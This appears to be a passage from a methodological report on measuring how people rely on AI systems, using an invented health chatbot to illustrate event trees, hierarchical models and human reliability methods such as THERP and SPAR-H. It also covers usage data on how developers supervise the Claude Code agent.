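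Measures of trust and reliance can also miss a loss of skill. A doctor might accept an AI system's advice only when it is right and still become worse at diagnosis without it. According to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), conversations with AI corrected people's false beliefs but did not make them better at recognising new misinformation on their own. To detect this kind of harm, assessors need to test people occasionally without the system.

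### How supervision of AI agents changes

Product records can cover far more people than an experiment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026 on Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and can run commands on a user's computer. By default, Claude Code asks permission before each action, but users can set it to approve all actions automatically.

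Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

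Part of the change could come from which users remain. Suppose 20 of every 100 new users automatically approve everything in 45% of their sessions, and the other 80 do so in 14%. The average for new users is about 20%. If only the 20 who approve more often reach 750 sessions, the average rises to 45%, even though nobody has changed their behaviour. Anthropic could test this by following the same users from their first sessions. It also notes that some people may have changed the default setting to match their preferences, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions.

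More interruptions do not necessarily mean better protection. Users most often interrupted the agent to give it missing technical information or corrections (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is specifically to stop a dangerous action. An assessor would need to know how often the agent attempted something harmful and whether the user stopped it in time.

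Surveys can help explain these records by asking the same person about several habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. An agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the code, so careful code review is not evidence that a developer supervises the agent's actions carefully.

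In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices said they approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Knowing the risks may not make people more careful, though heavy users may also be more likely to hear about incidents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, and only 203 of 583 submissions were kept after the researchers removed incomplete, careless and duplicate ones and some submitted by bots.

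### What records of use leave out

People choose whether to use a product and when to stop, so its records cover a self-selected group. If visitors who get bad advice from the health chatbot don't return, the average satisfaction of its regular visitors will rise even if the advice stays the same. Self-selection can also affect experiments and surveys. METR's experiments lost the programmers and tasks that depended most on AI, and only about 2% of the people it emailed for a survey of technical workers in early 2026 responded.

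Incident reports have a further problem, because the number of reports depends on people's willingness to report as well as on the number of incidents:

$$\text{reports} = \text{visits} \times \text{rate of harm} \times \text{share of harms reported}$$

Suppose the health service receives 12 reports of harm from 100,000 visits. The actual number of harms would be about 60 if people report one in five, but about 1,200 if they report one in 100. A news story about the chatbot could double the number of reports without any change in its safety.

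The share of harms that people report also differs between types of harm. As noted earlier, visitors' complaints would miss people who stayed at home and died. Reports may also lack the details an assessor needs to prevent a repeat. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) say in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* that reports typically don't explain how the harm arose or who suffered it.

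Incident reports are still useful for discovering failures that nobody had listed. A single well-documented report can show that a failure is possible. The assessor can then measure how common it is in another way, such as by contacting a random sample of visitors a week after their chat. Some will not reply, but the assessor will know how many people they asked.

Chat records also usually end before the outcome. Linking them to medical records would help fill this gap, but the service would need visitors' permission, and those who gave it might differ from the rest. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial explicitly consented to researchers analysing their individual data.

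Privacy protections can limit what researchers can check. Anthropic used Claude to classify users' sessions and could not read the conversations to verify the results. In a separate analysis of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Claude labeled 73% as involving a person. Where Anthropic could check, Claude had sometimes detected human involvement that was not there, so the true share is probably lower. To protect customers' privacy, the analysis also excluded groups of similar tasks that came from too few customers, which can hide the first signs of an unusual and dangerous use.

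### Releasing a product in stages

A phased release can provide the comparison group that ordinary usage data lacks. Suppose the health service divides the country into 40 areas and gives the chatbot to ten more areas each month, in random order. Residents still waiting for the chatbot then show what would have happened without it. The table gives invented figures for how many people per 100,000 received late treatment for an emergency.

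| | October | November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas that get the chatbot in November | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Areas still waiting | 50 | 58 | +8 |

Comparing November with October in the first group alone would blame the chatbot for ten extra cases. But the waiting areas had eight extra cases without it, perhaps because hospitals are busier in winter. The estimated effect of the chatbot is the difference between the two changes:

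$$(60 - 50) - (58 - 50) = 2$$

The assessor would also need a margin of error based on how much areas normally differ, because two extra cases could easily be due to chance.

If the service did not choose the order at random, the release may still be a useful natural experiment, which is a comparison created by events outside the researcher's control. Its value depends on why some areas went first. An order based on when each area's computer system was ready might have little to do with patients' health. But if the service started where doctors were scarcest, the first areas would differ from the others in a way that affects late treatment. Checking whether the groups followed similar trends before the release can reveal some of these differences, but not all.

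The comparison should include all residents, whether or not they use the chatbot. Comparing users in the first areas with everyone in the waiting areas would reintroduce self-selection. But including everyone makes a serious effect on a few users hard to see. If 5% of people with an emergency consult the chatbot and it makes late treatment 20% more common among them, the rate for the whole area rises by only 1%.

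For a more sensitive test, the service could randomly offer half of its website visitors the chatbot and the rest the usual symptom pages. It would still have to find out what happened to both groups. Under both plans, as in other controlled studies, people in the comparison group may reach the chatbot anyway, and an update may change it partway through. If the service cannot keep the version fixed, it can release each update in random order too.

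The area-by-area plan has no comparison group after four months, because every area has the chatbot by then. To study slower harms, the service could keep a few randomly chosen areas waiting for longer. This is easier to justify while nobody knows whether the chatbot helps. The service should decide in advance what evidence of benefit or harm would end the wait.

To learn how much workers value AI tools they already use, METR has proposed removing access for a month from some randomly chosen workers. The same method could measure effects on safety, but losing a tool is different from never having had it. People who have stopped practising a skill may do worse during the month without AI than if they had never used it, which would make the AI look more beneficial than it is.

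## Estimating how much people vary

Experiments and usage records describe only the people they covered. A safety assessment must cover everyone who will use the system, including people who rely on it far more than the average user. An assessor therefore has to estimate both the average across all users and the spread around it, but many studies report only the average.

### Two populations with the same average

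Suppose two health services run the same chatbot, and visitors to each accept its wrong advice 20% of the time on average. Each visitor has their own rate, between 0% and 100%. Statisticians often describe such rates with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. The average rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the larger *a* + *b* is, the more alike the visitors' rates are.

At one service, which has a varied population, the rates follow Beta(0.5, 2). The curve is highest near zero and has a long tail. For this distribution, the share of people whose rate is below *x* is

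$$F(x) = 1.5\,x^{0.5} - 0.5\,x^{1.5}$$

A third of visitors accept wrong advice less than 5% of the time. But *F*(0.5) is 0.88, so about 12% of visitors accept it more than half the time. If everyone receives the same amount of wrong advice, those 12% account for 38% of the wrong advice that visitors accept.

The other service's users are similar to one another. Their rates follow Beta(20, 80), which has a narrow peak around 20%. Nearly everyone accepts wrong advice between 13% and 28% of the time, and almost nobody accepts it more than half the time.

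Clearer wording that makes everyone slightly more careful might be enough for the uniform population. In the varied population, the typical visitor is already careful, with a rate of about 12%, so the service needs a safeguard that works for the most trusting visitors.

### The average and the next user

A confidence interval for the mean expresses how precisely a study has located the average. A prediction interval for a new user gives the range in which that person's own rate will probably fall. If rates follow a bell curve, the 95% intervals are

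$$\text{confidence interval} = m \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad \text{prediction interval} = m \pm 1.96\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

where *m* is the average, *s* is the standard deviation of people's rates and *n* is the number of people. As *n* grows, the confidence interval shrinks towards nothing, but the prediction interval never gets narrower than 1.96 standard deviations either way.

The rates in the varied population don't follow a bell curve, and the formula would give a prediction interval of −22% to 62% for a new visitor's rate. An assessor should instead take the interval from the percentiles of the fitted distribution, as in this table. The table assumes that the study measured each participant's rate exactly.

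| | Varied population | Uniform population |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 20% | 20% |
| Confidence interval with 100 people | 16% to 24% | 19% to 21% |
| Confidence interval with 10,000 people | 19.6% to 20.4% | 19.9% to 20.1% |
| Prediction interval for a new visitor | 0% to 75% | 13% to 28% |

In practice the prediction interval should be somewhat wider, because the study also has to estimate the shape of the distribution.

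Readers easily mistake a narrow confidence interval for evidence that people behave alike. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues report three randomised experiments on how people read scientific findings, and conclude that even experts confuse the precision of an estimate with the predictability of individual outcomes. An assessor can reduce this confusion by reporting both the confidence interval and an interval for individual outcomes, along with the share of users whose rate exceeds a dangerous level.

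### Repeated answers from one person

Studies often give each participant several tasks because recruiting people is expensive. However, someone who has accepted three wrong answers will probably accept a fourth, so their later responses add less information than responses from new people would. The within-person correlation measures how alike one person's responses are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than responses from different people, and 1 if each person always responds in the same way.

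The usual correction comes from studies that recruit patients in groups, such as all the patients at one clinic. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the formula for the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the sample a study needs. With *m* answers from each person and a within-person correlation of *r*, it is

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\,r$$

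If 100 people do ten tasks each and the correlation is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 1,000 answers then give as much information as about 1,000/3.7 = 270 independent ones. For an average of 20%, the margin of error is about 4.8 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for 1,000 independent answers.

Giving each person more tasks soon adds little. If the same 100 people did 100 tasks each, their 10,000 answers would be worth about 326 independent ones, and no number of tasks would raise that above 333. Giving 200 people five tasks each would produce only 1,000 answers, but they would be worth about 455 independent ones.

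The correlation measures how much people vary. When rates follow a beta distribution, it equals 1/(*a* + *b* + 1), which is 0.29 for the varied population and 0.01 for the uniform one. In the uniform population, 1,000 answers from 100 people would give about as much information as 920 independent answers.

### Separating people from tasks and chance

Participants' scores vary more than their underlying habits do, because each score also contains luck. In an experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people each judged 16 used-car prices with AI advice. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, which looks like a large difference between people. But if everyone had the same 64% chance of being right on each car, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about

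$$\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{16}} = 0.12$$

or 12 points. The scores therefore give no sign that some participants were better than others.

A hierarchical model separates these sources of variation. In a simple version, the chance that a person accepts wrong advice depends on an overall average, an effect for the person and an effect for the task:

$$\text{log odds of accepting} = \text{average} + \text{person}_i + \text{task}_j$$

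Log odds are a scale on which 0 means a 50% chance and −1.4 means about 20%. The model estimates all the effects together, along with the standard deviations of the person effects and the task effects. It can do this because different people attempt the same tasks and each person attempts several. As a result, someone who happened to get difficult tasks will not look unusually gullible.

Mishra and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to whether people judged the prices correctly. The standard deviation was practically zero between people and 0.93 log odds between cars. People may still have differed in how much they relied on the AI because, as shown earlier, people can rely on an AI differently and be equally accurate.

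Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, estimated people's reliance on AI separately from their skill. They reanalysed data that Bansal and colleagues released in 2021, in which 1,338 people saw an AI system's answer before giving their own. Some judged whether book or beer reviews were positive, and others answered questions from the American law school admission test. The statistical model included a judgement effect for each person, which raised or lowered their accuracy on every question, and a deference effect, which raised it when the AI was right and lowered it by the same amount when the AI was wrong. The table shows how much people varied in each effect, as standard deviations in log odds.

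| Task | AI accuracy | Judgement | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 84% | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Beer reviews | 84% | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Law school test | 65% | 0.77 | 0.73 |

An assessor can turn these figures into rates. Suppose a typical person accepts wrong advice 20% of the time, and people vary as much as they did on the beer reviews. Among people with typical judgement, someone whose deference is one standard deviation above average would accept it 33% of the time, and someone one standard deviation below would accept it 11% of the time. If judgement also varies and is unrelated to deference, about 8% of people would accept wrong advice more than half the time, a share much closer to the varied population's than to the uniform one's.

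These figures are a starting point for planning a study of the health chatbot, but they can't replace that study. The AI was a text classifier that could not hold a conversation, and mistakes in judging beer reviews are harmless.

A study samples questions as well as people. Bansal and colleagues found that people with AI did better than either people alone or the AI alone on all three tasks. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample from a larger set, the advantage held for both kinds of review but became uncertain for the law school test. The estimate for that test was 4.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 9.9. The interval was wide because the study used only 20 questions from the test, and recruiting more people would not have solved this. Similarly, a chatbot study in which 2,000 people all respond to the same five wrong answers provides little evidence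 about how they would respond to a sixth.

For the pooled estimate in the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues used a hierarchical model to predict results for participants and tasks outside the trial. A safety assessment needs such predictions, but they hold only for people and tasks similar to those studied.

### Estimates for small groups and individuals

Hierarchical models also draw the results of small groups towards the overall average, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose visitors accept wrong advice 20% of the time overall, but four of the eight participants with limited English accepted it when each saw one wrong answer. Taking their 50% at face value would give too much weight to eight people, and ignoring it would be reckless. The model compromises:

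$$\text{estimate} = \text{overall rate} + w \times (\text{group's rate} - \text{overall rate})$$

The weight *w* is the variance between groups divided by the sum of that variance and the sampling variance. If groups typically differ from the average by about 10 percentage points, the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. The sampling variance for eight people is 0.2 × 0.8/8 = 0.02, so *w* is one-third and the estimate is 30%. If 40 of 80 people had accepted the wrong answer, *w* would be 0.83 and the estimate 45%.

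Partial pooling makes estimates more accurate on average across many groups, but it can understate the danger to a group that really is different. For the eight participants, the 95% interval around the 30% estimate runs from about 14% to 46%, compared with 16% to 84% using their results alone. If the assessor already has reason to think that people with limited English misread the chatbot's advice, the sensible response is to recruit more of them.

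The same caution applies to individuals. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed 667 people who answered questions alone and then with a chatbot. Their statistical model gave no confident estimate that the chatbot made any particular person less accurate. But each person answered only three questions alone and nine with the chatbot, and the model drew individual estimates towards the average benefit, so a few people could have done worse with the chatbot without being identified. Riedl and Weidmann therefore make no claims about individual users.

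They found that people's ability without AI and their ability with it were only moderately correlated, at 0.34. An assessor therefore can't reliably identify the users at most risk by testing how well people do without the system.

### When nobody in the study fails

Sometimes a study records no failures at all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent people all avoid failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that would produce no failures 5% of the time:

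$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With 20 people, this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139. A study in which all 20 participants followed the chatbot's emergency advice therefore rules out only failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence.

| People with no failures | Failure rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 20 | Above 13.9% |
| 50 | Above 5.8% |
| 100 | Above 3.0% |
| 300 | Above 1.0% |
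| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |

For more than about 30 people, 3/*n* is a good approximation. Some industries build this bound into their rules, as a later section describes.

The bound requires independent observations. If 100 people do ten tasks each without a failure, treating the 1,000 answers as independent would appear to rule out failure rates above 0.3%. The assessor cannot correct for within-person correlation by estimating it from the study, because a study without failures cannot show whether failures cluster in the same people. Counting each person once is safer. The study then rules out that more than 3% of people would fail at least once in ten such tasks.

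The bound also applies only to the average across users. A sample of 300 people could show no failures even if one person in 200 always fails, because it would miss all such people about 22% of the time.

### Comparing subgroups

Dividing participants into subgroups can show who is at greater risk, but a study large enough to measure an overall effect is usually too small to compare effects between subgroups. If an assessor splits a trial into halves, such as older and younger visitors, the difference between the effects in the two halves has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many people, and a difference half that size takes 16 times as many.

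A common mistake is to compare significance levels instead of effects. In the Active Site trial, participants without AI who had higher nonverbal reasoning scores were significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells (odds ratio 1.95, *p* = 0.020). Among those with AI, the odds ratio was almost the same, at 1.84, but was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.075). Significance in only one group doesn't show that AI made up for weaker reasoning. Hong and colleagues tested the difference between the groups directly and found no evidence of one (*p* = 0.90).

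They also found no evidence that the effect of AI depended on earlier experience with biology or with language models. With 153 participants and only one task that had enough successes to analyse, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. A developer should not cite a result like this as evidence that a product is equally safe for everyone.

Comparing subgroups also reveals only the variation associated with recorded traits. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found no significant relationship between how much people relied on AI advice and their age, gender, education or employment. An assessor who compared only subgroups defined by these traits might conclude that people rely on AI to a similar extent, even if individuals within each subgroup differed greatly.

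### When the sample differs from the users

The source of participants can change the estimate. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares tutors with people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, on decisions about tutoring. In three of the four ways of presenting the AI's suggestions, the Prolific participants over-relied on the AI more than the tutors did when it was wrong. Without suggestions, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they were wrong on the same questions. An assessor would probably overestimate tutors' over-reliance by testing only Prolific participants, or underestimate the public's by testing only tutors.

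Reweighting can correct some of these differences. Suppose 160 participants in the chatbot study can easily see a doctor and accept wrong advice 15% of the time, while 40 cannot and accept it 35% of the time. The average is 19%. If half of the chatbot's real visitors can't easily see a doctor, the two groups should count equally, which gives an average of 25%.

The correction costs precision. Each of the 160 people now has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each of the 40 has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights:

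$$\frac{(160 \times 0.625 + 40 \times 2.5)^2}{160 \times 0.625^2 + 40 \times 2.5^2} = 128$$

The 200 participants are worth about 128 from a representative sample, since the estimate now depends heavily on only 40 people.

Reweighting works only if the participants in each group behave like the users they stand for. People who volunteer to test a chatbot may trust AI more than other people of the same age and education, and weighting by age and education would not correct for that difference. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people who trusted AI more were substantially more likely to follow its wrong advice. But other studies mentioned earlier found no link between general trust and reliance, so an assessor should check whether a trait predicts reliance on the product before weighting by it.

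Frequency of use is another candidate. In the study of advice-taking that found no demographic differences, people who used generative AI more often relied more on its advice, but the correlation was only 0.16. Frequency therefore accounted for less than 3% of the variation in reliance, so weighting by it would correct little.

How often each person visits matters more when the assessor decides whether to count users or visits. Suppose nine people each visit once and accept wrong advice 10% of the time, while a tenth person visits 11 times and accepts it 60% of the time. The average is 15% per user but 37.5% per visit. The assessor needs the per-visit figure to estimate how many times visitors will accept wrong advice, and can't get it from a study that recruits each person once unless there is also a record of how often they visit.

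Weighting cannot represent people who are missing from the sample. If no participant asked on behalf of a baby, the study contains no evidence about parents who do.

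## Putting human behaviour into a risk model

Studies of reliance give an assessor separate rates, such as how often users believe wrong advice. A risk model combines these rates with the system's error rate to estimate how many people will be harmed and which change would prevent the most harm. Engineers who assess nuclear power stations and spacecraft call this probabilistic risk assessment. They trace the sequences of events that could end in an accident and estimate the probability of each step. When members of the public use an AI system, several steps in the sequences that could lead to harm are human decisions.

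### An event tree for the health chatbot

An event tree starts with one event and branches wherever more than one thing could happen next. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the share of cases that follow it. All the numbers in this example are invented. In one year, 20,000 people with an urgent condition consult the health chatbot, which wrongly tells 5% of them that they can stay at home. Of the people wrongly told this, 60% believe it. Of those who get the right advice, 30% ignore it.

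| Advice | What the person does | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Believes it and stays at home | 20,000 × 0.05 × 0.60 | 600 |
| Wrong | Seeks care anyway | 20,000 × 0.05 × 0.40 | 400 |
| Right | Ignores it and stays at home | 20,000 × 0.95 × 0.30 | 5,700 |
| Right | Seeks care | 20,000 × 0.95 × 0.70 | 13,300 |

In total, 6,300 people miss urgent care, and fewer than one in ten of them had wrong advice. The tree also allows the assessor to compare improvements:

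| Change | Missed cases | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,300 | |
| Halve the chatbot's error rate | 6,150 | 2% |
| Halve belief in wrong advice | 6,000 | 5% |
| Halve the share who ignore right advice | 3,450 | 45% |

Halving the error rate gives 500 more people the right advice. If they had received the wrong advice, 300 of them would have believed it. But 150 ignore the right advice, so the improvement prevents only 150 missed cases. Even a chatbot that never made a mistake would leave 6,000 missed cases. People may ignore the phone line's nurses just as often, so this is not necessarily a reason to withhold the chatbot. To find out, the assessor would need a second tree for the phone line.

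The tree counts missed cases, but risk also depends on how bad each outcome is. People who ignored the right advice have at least read it, and many may change their minds when they get worse. Suppose 2% of them suffer lasting injury, compared with 10% of those who believed they could stay at home. The expected number of injuries is then 114 in the first group and 60 in the second, or 174 in total. Halving the chatbot's errors would prevent 16% of these injuries and halving ignored advice would prevent 33%, so ignored advice is still the better target, but by a much smaller margin than when only missed cases are counted.

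An assessor can add branches for other failures, such as the omitted symptoms found earlier with STPA. Suppose 20% of users leave out a key symptom, and the chatbot gives wrong advice 17% of the time when they do and 2% of the time when they include it. The overall error rate is still 5%, but 680 of the 1,000 wrong answers follow an omission. Asking better questions may help the chatbot more than better medical knowledge would. The error rate in the tree therefore has to come from conversations with users, not from a model-only test.

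### Replacing single figures with ranges

The assessor will not know that exactly 60% of users believe wrong advice. Suppose the available studies support only ranges, from 40% to 80% for belief in wrong advice and from 15% to 45% for ignoring right advice. Putting the lowest and highest values into the tree gives between 3,250 and 9,350 missed cases, but not how likely the values in between are. Monte Carlo simulation estimates this by repeated random draws:

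1. Draw a value at random from each range.
2. Put the values into the tree and record the number of missed cases.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report how often each result occurred.

In one draw, people might believe wrong advice 52% of the time and ignore right advice 37% of the time, which gives 520 + 7,030 = 7,550 missed cases. If every value in a range is equally likely and the two rates are unrelated, the average across draws is 6,300 missed cases, and 95% of the results fall between about 3,600 and 9,000.

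The assessor can find which input causes this spread by fixing one rate at its middle value and letting the other vary. The result ranges only from 6,100 to 6,500 when the rate of ignored advice is fixed at 30%, but from 3,450 to 9,150 when the rate of belief in wrong advice is fixed at 60%. Uncertainty about ignored advice accounts for 99.5% of the variance in the simulation, so the next study should measure that rate.

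These ranges describe lack of knowledge about the average user, not differences between individual users or chance variation in the number of missed cases from year to year. An assessor can keep these separate by running one simulation inside another. The outer simulation draws possible values for the rates, and the inner one uses them to simulate a year of individual cases. For 20,000 urgent cases, chance shifts the number of missed cases by only about 130 in either direction. Chance matters more for rare outcomes. If the model predicts an average of five deaths a year, chance alone could produce anything from one to ten.

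*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends Paté-Cornell's 1996 scale for how fully an analysis treats uncertainty. Identifying a hazard is level 0, and giving a single best estimate, such as 6,300 missed cases, is level 3. At level 4, the analyst draws one curve that gives the probability of each amount of harm, but this mixes variability with lack of knowledge. At level 5, the analyst draws a separate curve for each plausible set of assumptions, so readers can see how much harm might vary under one set and how much the curves differ between sets.

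### Estimating human error from working conditions

When nobody has measured how often people get a step wrong, an assessor can estimate it with human reliability analysis, a group of engineering methods for predicting human error rates in a defined task and setting. Nuclear engineers often use one called SPAR-H, which starts with a basic error rate and adjusts it for working conditions. According to the online guide *SPAR-H*, the basic rate is 1 in 100 for diagnosis (working out what is happening and what to do) and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out a known procedure.

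The analyst then multiplies the basic rate by eight factors, which include available time, stress, complexity and training. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, explain that the multipliers typically represent normal, degraded and severely degraded performance, and that some factors also allow for better-than-normal performance.

Suppose a nurse on the health service's phone line reviews the chatbot's advice. With invented multipliers of 2 for stress, 5 for lack of time and 0.5 for thorough training, the chance of missing an urgent case is

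$$0.01 \times 2 \times 5 \times 0.5 = 0.05$$

or 5%. The factors also suggest remedies. If the nurse had enough time, the estimate would fall to 1%.

SPAR-H guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adds two steps, allowing for the influence of earlier errors and applying a minimum error probability. The minimum is needed because multiplying small probabilities quickly gives results too low to be credible. Three checks that each miss 1% of errors would together miss one in a million if they were independent, but few organisations could run checks that reliably.

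These basic rates are for trained staff, and the method is a poor guide to what the public will do. Someone who ignores advice to go to hospital may do so because they have nobody to look after their children, not because they made a slip. Even for trained staff, *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) identifies scarce data and reliance on expert judgement as persistent limitations.

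A newer method may be easier to adapt. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) bases its analysis on five functions: detecting information, understanding it, deciding, acting and coordinating between teams. The first four fit a chatbot user quite well, since the user has to notice the danger signs, understand that they apply, decide to go to hospital and get there. An assessor could use this structure but measure the rates with the chatbot's own users.

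### When one error makes another more likely

A nurse who assessed patients alone might miss 1% of urgent cases. A nurse who first reads the chatbot's opinion that a patient can stay at home may miss many more. A nuclear industry handbook from 1983 addressed this problem with a method called THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. It has five levels of dependence between one error and the next. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, express all five in one formula:

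$$\text{chance of second error after a first} = a + (1-a)k$$

Here *k* is the chance of the second error if the two errors are independent, and *a* is the degree of dependence. The table applies the formula to a nurse with a 1% miss rate who checks 1,000 urgent cases that the chatbot got wrong.

| Dependence | *a* | THERP's formula | Nurse's miss rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
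| Zero | 0 | *k* | 1% | 10 |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 6% | 60 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 15% | 151 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + *k*)/2 | 50.5% | 505 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1,000 |

Analysts choose a level of dependence based on how closely the two tasks are related in function, place and time. This choice affects the result far more than the nurse's skill does. With high dependence, halving the basic miss rate to 0.5% would only reduce the number of errors that get through from 505 to about 503.

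Yang and Park point out that the values of *a* never had a documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Yang and Park estimated new values from records of students starting up a simulated nuclear reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the degree of dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%.

Those estimates are very uncertain. The two estimates of 100% come from pairs in which students failed the first action only once or twice. Yang and Park also assumed a basic error rate of 0.1%, although students failed the first action in these pairs between 6% and 33% of the time. If the students' basic error rate for the second action were 20%, the lowest estimate of dependence would fall to zero. The results give good reason to doubt THERP's fixed values, but they can't replace those values yet.

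Under newer NRC guidance, assessors consider how the first failure changes the context for later actions. An assessor could apply this to the nurse, since the chatbot's summary may omit a symptom and its conclusion may discourage the nurse from looking further. If so, the nurse should read the patient's own words and decide before seeing the chatbot's advice.

### Are human and AI errors independent?

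Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, proposes judging an AI system by how reliable it is together with a person. The paper responds to a benchmark of laboratory safety whose creators called current models unsafe because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour argues that a weaker model could still help, because an accident requires both the person and the AI to miss the same hazard. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots 60%, the chance that both miss one is

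$$0.20 \times 0.40 = 0.08$$

The researcher alone would miss 20% of hazards, so adding a mediocre assistant appears to catch more than half of the hazards the researcher would miss. This calculation assumes that their errors are independent. Radpour justifies the assumption by arguing that AI does not get tired or become used to breaking rules, so it should fail in different places from people.

THERP's formula can be used to test how much depends on that assumption.

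| Dependence | Chance that the person misses a hazard the AI missed | Chance that both miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 20% | 8% |
| Low | 24% | 9.6% |
| Moderate | 31% | 12.6% |
| High | 60% | 24% |
| Complete | 100% | 40% |

With high dependence, the pair misses more hazards than the researcher alone. The assistant becomes harmful once the degree of dependence exceeds 37.5%.

A researcher's errors and an AI's can be related because some hazards are hard for everyone to see, or because the AI changes how the researcher works. Shared blind spots alone can't make the pair worse than the researcher. If the researcher still misses 20% of hazards overall, the two can't both miss more than 20%. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) examines such limits, which THERP's complete dependence assumption can contradict. The pair can do worse than the researcher alone only if the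 AI makes the researcher less careful, for example if the researcher stops looking when no warning appears.

There is evidence that AI can influence people this strongly. In the dermatology study described earlier, Chanda and colleagues found that physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI was wrong, a degree of dependence of about 35%. If the laboratory assistant had the same effect, the researcher and the assistant would both miss about 19% of hazards, hardly better than the 20% the researcher would miss alone. However, the dermatology system gave wrong answers with sources attached, and an assistant that just fails to mention a hazard may be less persuasive.

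The 8% figure also assumes that the researcher acts on every correct warning. If the researcher dismissed 30% of the warnings about hazards they had missed, the failure rate would rise from 8% to 11.6%, even if the errors were independent.

Radpour acknowledges that the benefit depends on people acting on warnings and calls correlated errors the most dangerous case, but argues that errors stay largely uncorrelated when the AI acts as an adviser or an extra check. The paper cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. That result supports using clinicians and AI together, but it does not show that their errors are independent, because other combinations of error rates and dependence could also give 12%.

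Radpour is right that an accuracy threshold for the AI assistant is not enough to determine whether it makes a laboratory safer. The order in which the researchers and the assistant work may matter more. If researchers list hazards before they see the assistant's list, its omissions cannot affect their first search. They might still search less carefully because they expect help, so an assessor should compare their first lists with those of researchers who have no assistant.

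### A single multiplier for people and organisations

Some researchers want to represent the whole human side of a system with one variable. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, found no risk formula with an explicit term for how well people, technology and organisation fit together. They propose multiplying Kaplan and Garrick's set of scenarios, likelihoods and consequences by a "socio-technical alignment" variable:

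$$R = STA \times \{(s_i, f_i, c_i)\}$$

The variable is greater than 0 and at most 2. A value below 1 means that a good fit reduces the risk, 1 means no effect, and a value above 1 means that a poor fit increases it. It depends on three parts:

- **Technical**: whether the developers explain the AI system's task, workings and limits.
- **Human**: the operators' competence, knowledge and trust in the system.
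- **Organisational**: the safety culture and the quality of training.

All three have to be good for the value to fall below 1.

Flehmig and colleagues use the example of a control room for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds. A warning gives operators time to contain the leak before an automatic emergency shutdown. They compare a simple design with one that adds a monitor for the AI system and a check on its input data.

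A conventional analysis would probably favour the second design, because the extra components should reduce the number of missed leaks. But operators may not understand the monitor, and it complicates their work. They also need a procedure for when the AI, the monitor and their own judgement disagree. Flehmig and colleagues conclude that without better training and procedures, the additional safeguards could increase the risk.

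That warning is useful, but the case is qualitative. "Capturing Uncertainty from Human-AI Interaction in the Safety Assessment of AI Systems" does not calculate the variable for either design, specify how to combine its three parts or set a scale for measuring them. It states that the example is not a formal validation and leaves developing validated measures to future work.

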